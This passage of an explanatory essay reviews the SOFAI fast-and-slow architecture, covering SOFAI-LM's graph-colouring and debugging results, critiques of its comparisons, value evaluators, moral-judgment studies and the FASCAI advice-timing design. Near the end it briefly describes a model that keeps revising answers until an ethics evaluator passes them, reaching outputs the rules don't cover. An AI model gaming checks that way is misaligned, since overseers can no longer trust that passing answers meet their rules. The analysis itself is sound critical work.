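In August 2025 Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues replaced DSATUR with a reasoning model. They describe the resulting system, SOFAI-LM, in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*. In the main experiments, the fast solver is IBM's Granite 3.3 8B with its thinking mode off, and the slow solver is DeepSeek R1 8B. Both are small models, with about 8 billion parameters each. The fast solver gets up to 15 attempts.

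Yan and colleagues still defined SOFAI's slow solvers as symbolic in 2026, but SOFAI-LM uses a reasoning model as its slow solver, and only its checker is symbolic. Unlike DSATUR, which always reaches the right answer given enough time, a reasoning model can fail however long it runs, and SOFAI-LM accepts the model's answer as final.

Besides graph colouring, the researchers used the Python and C++ parts of DebugBench, a collection of 4,253 programs with planted bugs. Here the correctness score is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passes on LeetCode, a website for programming practice. In one example, a function was supposed to return the *k*th smallest factor of *n*. For *n* = 4 and *k* = 3 the answer is 4, because the factors are 1, 2 and 4, but the model's first repair returned −1. The module sent the model the failing input, the expected output and the actual output,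 and the second repair passed every test.

| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring 25-vertex graphs | 42% | 2% |
| Debugging Python | 70% | 37% |
| Debugging C++ | 73% | 40% |

Since the reasoning model alone coloured only 2% of the graphs, nearly all of the 42% must come from the fast solver and its feedback. The charts comparing the two use only solvable graphs, so unproved "not solvable" answers can't inflate the result as they could for SOFAI-v2. Success rose most within the first five attempts and kept rising up to 15. In IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, however, Rossi says that one or two rounds are often enough.

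In graph colouring, the model did better when the module listed each error on its own line than when it put the same information on one line. It also did better with a short memory, containing only past problems and their correct solutions, than with one that included every failed attempt and comment. Multi-line feedback with the short memory produced the 42% result, at an average of 27 seconds per graph. The debugging experiments used only single-line feedback, so it is unknown whether multi-line feedback would work better there too.

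Khandelwal and colleagues also varied what the reasoning model receives when the fast solver fails. In graph colouring, it did best with the problem alone, and failed attempts made it worse. In debugging, failed attempts helped, and in the additional model pairings the full history helped most. They conjecture that this depends on how much of the attempt has to change. A planted bug affects one spot, so a nearly correct program is a good place to start, whereas a bad colouring may need changes all over the graph, which makes the old attempt a distraction. Yan and colleagues' robot results fit this explanation, since starting the slow solver from a rejected path lowered the success rate.

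Another possible reason is that in debugging, the full history contains test results that the reasoning model could not have worked out, while in colouring, the feedback contains only information already in the graph. But this can't be the full explanation, because in debugging a failed program was useful even without its test results.

### Whether the language model really beats the reasoning model

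The title's claim is true of the systems as tested, but the comparison is uneven. The language model had up to 15 attempts, with a checker to recognise success, while the reasoning model apparently had one. Suppose the reasoning model had a 2% chance of success on every graph and its attempts were independent. With 15 attempts and a checker, it would succeed 1 − 0.98¹⁵ of the time, or about 26%, without any feedback. Real graphs differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate of how much retrying can contribute.

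The paper's supplement repeats the comparison with other pairs of models, but the reasoning model never gets the same feedback. The closest case uses Granite for both roles, with thinking off in the fast solver and on in the slow one. With five or more attempts, Granite without thinking beat Granite with thinking on both tasks, but only the non-thinking version had the feedback loop. The obvious missing experiment would put the reasoning model in the loop with the same checker and total time. Another useful control would be to tell the language model only that its answer was wrong, to separate the value of specific feedback from that of another try.

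The debugging experiment has a further problem, because it uses the same tests for feedback and for the final score. The language model sees the expected output for cases it has failed, while the reasoning model working alone sees none. A program is unlikely to pass a large test suite by hard-coding the answers to a few cases, so most of the repairs are probably real. Still, programmers rarely have a complete set of tests, and the experiment would have been a better measure of ordinary debugging if some tests had been kept back for the final score.

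Other work suggests that reasoning is a large advantage on graph problems. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) includes Qwen3-8B, which was also tried as a slow solver in SOFAI-LM. On graphs of 31 to 50 vertices, Qwen3-8B scored 0.63 out of 1 with thinking and 0.10 without. The gap remained when one correct answer among several attempts was enough, with scores of 0.87 and 0.37. But small and medium-sized reasoning models are still less accurate on harder problems. In *GTA* (2026), another set of graph tasks, the accuracy of QwQ-32B fell from 86% on easy tasks to 38% on hard ones.

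The strongest models are much more capable than those in SOFAI-LM. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models, without feedback, on several kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six did well on the three easiest levels of graph colouring, but only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate at medium difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles. On harder puzzles, models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which 9to5Mac reports scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

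A model can also write its own symbolic solver. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs to answer questions about graphs. It answered 87% correctly on graphs of 10 vertices and 80% on graphs of 1,000. At 10,000 vertices its accuracy fell to 50%, mostly because of programs that failed to run, missing outputs and inputs too long for the model. Accuracy at that size was 87% when those cases were excluded. These tasks differ from SOFAI-LM's, but a model that writes its own solver doesn't need anyone to connect one like DSATUR in advance.

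### A separate module or built-in control

AI companies have meanwhile let models decide how long to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude assesses each request and decides whether to think and how much. Users choose an effort level, which guides the amount of thinking without fixing it, and can cap the total output. According to Anthropic, this adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that at higher effort the model also runs more tests and double-checks more of its work before returning to the user. This covers much of what SOFAI-LM does in debugging, but the model itself controls the loop.

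OpenAI tried a separate router that sent each ChatGPT question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. It later withdrew the router from free users and those on the $5 plan and gave them the fast model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The Decoder also reports that many users had found the router opaque, and that a later version of ChatGPT offered automatic switching as an option in the settings. OpenAI kept routing for business customers in the GPT-5.5 period, and OpenAI (2026) announced in September that ChatGPT's voice mode can now call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. The ChatGPT router had to estimate a question's difficulty before any answer existed, so its problems are weak evidence against a module that judges answers.

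Some researchers argue that reasoning models still need outside supervision. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) describes language models as having limited ability to monitor and correct their own errors. *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models waste effort on easy problems, make mistakes along the way and change strategy without good reason. Its system adds a second model that rates each problem's difficulty, and this rating determines how many steps the reasoning model may take. The system also counts words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the reasoning. When these become too frequent, the second model looks for errors and inserts advice. At the step limit, the system makes the reasoning model answer.

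On three sets of mathematics problems, this raised the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 84.0% to 85.7% and cut the text it generated by a third. A stronger version reached 87.0%. But Dong and colleagues also tested S-GRPO, which trains the reasoning model itself to stop sooner. S-GRPO reached 84.7% and generated even less text, so most of the saving doesn't require a second model.

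The case for a separate module is therefore weak for deciding how long a model should think. There is a much stronger case for using one to check whether answers are right, because an exact check catches errors from any model. But a reasoning model can use the same check, either in SOFAI's loop or by running the tests itself. SOFAI-LM's module also has rules for when to give up and what to pass on, but no one has yet compared these rules with a capable model making the same decisions.

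SOFAI-LM needs no extra training, but someone has to write the evaluation and feedback for each kind of problem. For graph colouring this takes a few lines of code, and DebugBench already came with tests. Checking an answer against human values would be much harder.

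## The case for trustworthy and value-aligned decisions

People often have an impulse and, on reflection, decide not to act on it. Fabiano and colleagues describe this as one way people keep their actions in line with their values, and they hope a machine with a separate metacognitive module will do the same. The fast solver would propose an answer, and the module would stop it if it conflicted with the values the machine's designers had set.

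In the interview with IBM's own magazine, Rossi argues that a company can't rely on a language model to apply the right values in a given setting, because its training data contains noise, bias and partial viewpoints. SOFAI would therefore add evaluators, which compare each answer with the company's policies, ethical standards or rules for the task. If an evaluator finds a problem, the system prompts the model for a better version. A company could use different evaluators in different countries or departments, and when its guidelines changed, it would replace the evaluators instead of retraining the model. People could also audit decisions by tracing which solvers the system had used.

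Suppose a bank requires its assistant to include a risk warning whenever it mentions an investment. An evaluator spots an answer without the warning, and the model adds it. If the regulator later changes the required wording, the bank edits one rule. This approach is sensible, and SOFAI's feedback loop already has everything it needs.

Rossi says the team designed SOFAI for messy, real-world use, and expects businesses to run many models, tools and agents together, with SOFAI governing them. However, the article names no customer or product that uses SOFAI, and it presents some of these uses as hypothetical. In 2025, Fabiano and colleagues still listed the value alignment of language models as further work. They suggest that other solvers could supply information about values, either as explicit knowledge added to the model's prompt or as data for training it further. The second option requires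 retraining the model, which would give up one of the advantages Rossi describes.

### Grids, roads and queues

SOFAI's grid experiments have some bearing on values because a penalty can represent a norm. In *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (2022), Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues explained that a penalty on a move represents a rule about actions, such as not driving too fast, and a penalty on a cell represents one about outcomes, such as avoiding situations where people are in danger.

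On SOFAI's grid, breaking one of these rules carries a penalty equal to about 12 or 13 extra moves, so an agent can score better by breaking a rule than by obeying it. The designers also set a numerical penalty for every rule beforehand, and setting those numbers is much of the difficulty with real values.

Loreggia and colleagues studied MDFT without a metacognitive module. MDFT is the model of human choice that serves as SOFAI's slow solver on the grid. They wanted a machine that could predict when people were about to act unethically and warn them. In an online survey, 185 people chose between roads at a junction. Each road had one rating for how quickly it led to the destination and another for safety. The researchers turned the answers into routes across a grid and compared them with routes from MDFT and from a simpler method that takes a weighted average of the preferences for speed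 and safety.

MDFT came closer to the human routes at every weighting. A limitation of averaging helps explain why. Suppose someone who cared only about speed would choose three roads with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and someone who cared only about safety would choose them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Every weighted average gives the middle road exactly 1/3 and at least one other road a probability at least as high, so averaging can't make the middle road the clear favorite. MDFT can reproduce people's preference for such a compromise.

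The best match came when MDFT gave 80% of its attention to the constraints and 20% to reaching the goal, which suggests that the respondents cared more about safety than speed. This is better evidence of human-likeness than SOFAI's own grid experiments, because people made the choices. But each person answered only a few separate questions, and nobody travelled a whole route. Choosing between two ratings may not have felt like a moral decision either. The match was also far from exact, with a difference of 0.26 at its lowest, where 0 means identical and the maximum is 0.69 or 1, depending on the logarithm used.

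Some of the same researchers also studied when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) opens with a ban on vehicles in a park. Read literally, the ban keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs, and it may let in drones. People handle such exceptions easily, and the researchers wanted to know how.

The researchers described 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and analysed 301 people's yes-or-no judgments about whether cutting in was acceptable. Participants also estimated how each case would affect the people waiting and the person cutting in, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Approval varied gradually across the cases, and a simple rule, such as allowing people to cut in unless they want the main service, did not explain the pattern. The estimates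 of what would happen if everyone did the same tracked the judgments most closely.

Awad and colleagues think that people use slow thinking to decide when to make an exception to a rule. To see whether deliberation changed people's judgments, they had half the participants estimate the consequences before judging and the other half judge first. They found no significant difference in any of the 25 cases. They conjecture that people had already weighed the consequences in reaching a judgment. Extra deliberation may also add little in cases like these. With only about 50 people per order in each setting, the study could have missed modest effects.

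The researchers then built a model that uses the facts of a case to estimate its consequences, and uses those estimates to predict a verdict. In a 2025 summary, Awad and colleagues say that the model outperforms standard machine-learning methods, but their results show it tied with one, XGBoost, at 78.7% accuracy. Its more important advantage is that people can read it and see which considerations lead to which verdict. The model predicts what people think is right, which may differ from what is right. Awad and colleagues made this distinction in a 2022 preprint of the study, calling their work descriptive ethics.

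None of these studies of moral judgment used SOFAI's module. SOFAI-LM and the robot system built by Yan and colleagues do use such a module, but not to check answers against values.

### Advising people who make the decision

Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023), in *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, propose a companion design called FASCAI (Fast and Slow Collaborative AI), in which people make decisions with a machine's advice. It uses nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Here, the nudge lies in when the person sees the advice:

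- **At once.** The person has no time to form an independent view and will probably think fast. An online shop might put a product straight into the customer's basket.
- **After a first decision.** The person has to compare two answers, which should prompt slow thinking. The shop might suggest an alternative after the customer has chosen something.
- **Only if asked.** The person decides first, and the machine then offers its advice. This should prompt metacognition, because the person has to consider whether they need help. The shop might ask whether the customer wants to see alternatives.

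The machine or the person can also decide alone. A controller chooses among these five arrangements based on the machine's confidence in its answer and whether the machine or the person has done better on similar problems.

| Machine's confidence | Machine has the better record | Person has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Person decides, then sees the advice | Person decides alone |
| Medium | Person sees the advice at once | Person decides, then may ask for the advice |
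| High | Machine decides alone | Person decides, then sees the advice |

A radiologist might work with a machine that has been right more often on similar scans. If the machine reports a possible tumour with medium confidence, the controller shows the advice at once and the radiologist makes the final decision. If its confidence is low, the radiologist first records an opinion, perhaps that the scan is clear, then sees the machine's answer and decides whether to change their opinion. If the radiologist has the better record and the machine has medium confidence, the system asks whether the radiologist wants the advice, and discloses the machine's confidence and past performance.

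People build values into the system when they fill in the table, and the controller only looks up the right cell. Ganapini and colleagues filled in the table to support good decisions, human learning and human control. A team that cared more about speed might show advice immediately in more cases.

The paper is inconsistent about the case where the machine has both high confidence and the better record. In one passage the machine shows its advice at once, but in another passage and in the table it decides alone. The difference matters a great deal to the person affected. Ganapini and colleagues expect that designers may not let the machine decide alone where the risk is too high. Showing the advice at once would then be the obvious substitute.

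A serious objection to that mode is that it exploits anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Ganapini and colleagues acknowledge that the mode makes it hard for people to depart from the machine's recommendation. They would use it only when needed, where people have done significantly worse than the machine, and they urge extreme care with groups such as children. They also point out that people remain free to reject the advice, but this defence is weak because the mode works by making people less likely to reject it.

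The paper reports no experiments. It lists questions for later research, including whether AI advice causes anchoring and whether a person and a machine make better decisions together than either does alone. Other researchers have since published evidence on both questions.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall and influenced them almost as much as their own earlier judgments did, but it also led them to abandon correct judgments for wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. Anchoring was stronger under time pressure, which is when a team might be most tempted to show advice immediately.

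Making advice optional may not protect people either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested people on difficult questions about films and supplied advice that was usually wrong. When people could request the advice, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 36% to 6% in one experiment. When the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, it fell from 35% to 1%. In an experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. This raises a concern about FASCAI's third mode, which relies on people knowing how sure they should be. However, FASCAI asks people to decide before it offers advice, which might reduce the effect.

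The evidence is more favorable for showing advice after a first decision. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles. People without help got 33% right, those who could consult ChatGPT's answers from the start got 49%, and those who answered alone first got 67%. The last group also consulted the AI about twice as often as the second. But the advice was always correct, so any change that made people use it more would have raised their scores. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) note from earlier studies that delaying advice may reduce excessive reliance on AI but also make people ignore good advice.

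### Scoring an answer against values

SOFAI has worked best where a program can score the answer exactly. A program can score compliance with some company policies this way, including the bank's rule about risk warnings. It can't do this for a requirement to treat customers fairly, because people disagree about what counts as fair, and there may be no procedure that settles whether a particular answer meets the requirement.

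A second language model could act as the judge, but it can make mistakes too, as GPT-4 did even in graph colouring, where the rules are exact. Newer models are much stronger, but moral questions are also much less exact. The queue study gives a rough idea of how hard moral judgments are to predict. Its best models, fitted to people's judgments about a single everyday rule, still mispredicted about one judgment in five. Some of that error must come from disagreement among the participants, which a better judge could not remove.

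An imperfect judge can still be useful. Suppose one answer in ten breaks a rule, and the judge misses 20% of the violations and wrongly rejects 20% of the acceptable answers. Out of 100 answers, it passes 2 bad ones and 72 good ones, so violations fall from 10% to under 3% of the answers that get through. But if the judge tends to miss the same mistakes as the model, and so misses 80% of the violations, it passes 8 bad answers and 72 good ones, and violations still make up 10%. The benefit depends on how well the judge catches the particular mistakes the model makes.

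Repeated feedback creates another risk, because a model that keeps revising its answer until it passes an ethics evaluator may end up with something the rules don't cover, like the drone in the park. SOFAI-v2's loop similarly pushed its model towards the unproved answer "not solvable".

Calling the slow solver would not necessarily help. A planner that searches longer finds a better route to whatever goal it has, good or bad. Similarly, Hussein Keke and colleagues explain that people who notice a conflict between two answers may use slow thinking to reconsider their first answer or merely to justify it. Many questions about values also have no equivalent of a symbolic planner. Passing the hard cases to a person might be a better fallback, and FASCAI could help with that. Ganapini and colleagues said in 2023 that they planned to combine it with SOFAI.

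The best defense of SOFAI is that every method of alignment has to deal with disputed values and imperfect judgment, and explicit rules at least let people see what the system enforces. If a bank's evaluator blocks too many harmless answers, staff can find the rule responsible, argue about it and change it the same day. It is much harder to find the source of a similar fault in a model's training. Awad and colleagues make a related argument for their model of moral judgment, which shows how each verdict depends on the facts and the estimated consequences.

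This is a good reason to prefer separate evaluators for rules that people can write down. The audit trail is of limited help when the fast solver is a language model, because it shows that the solver produced an answer but does not explain why it chose those words. If the evaluator is also a language model, a company can still replace it but can no longer inspect it by reading its rules.
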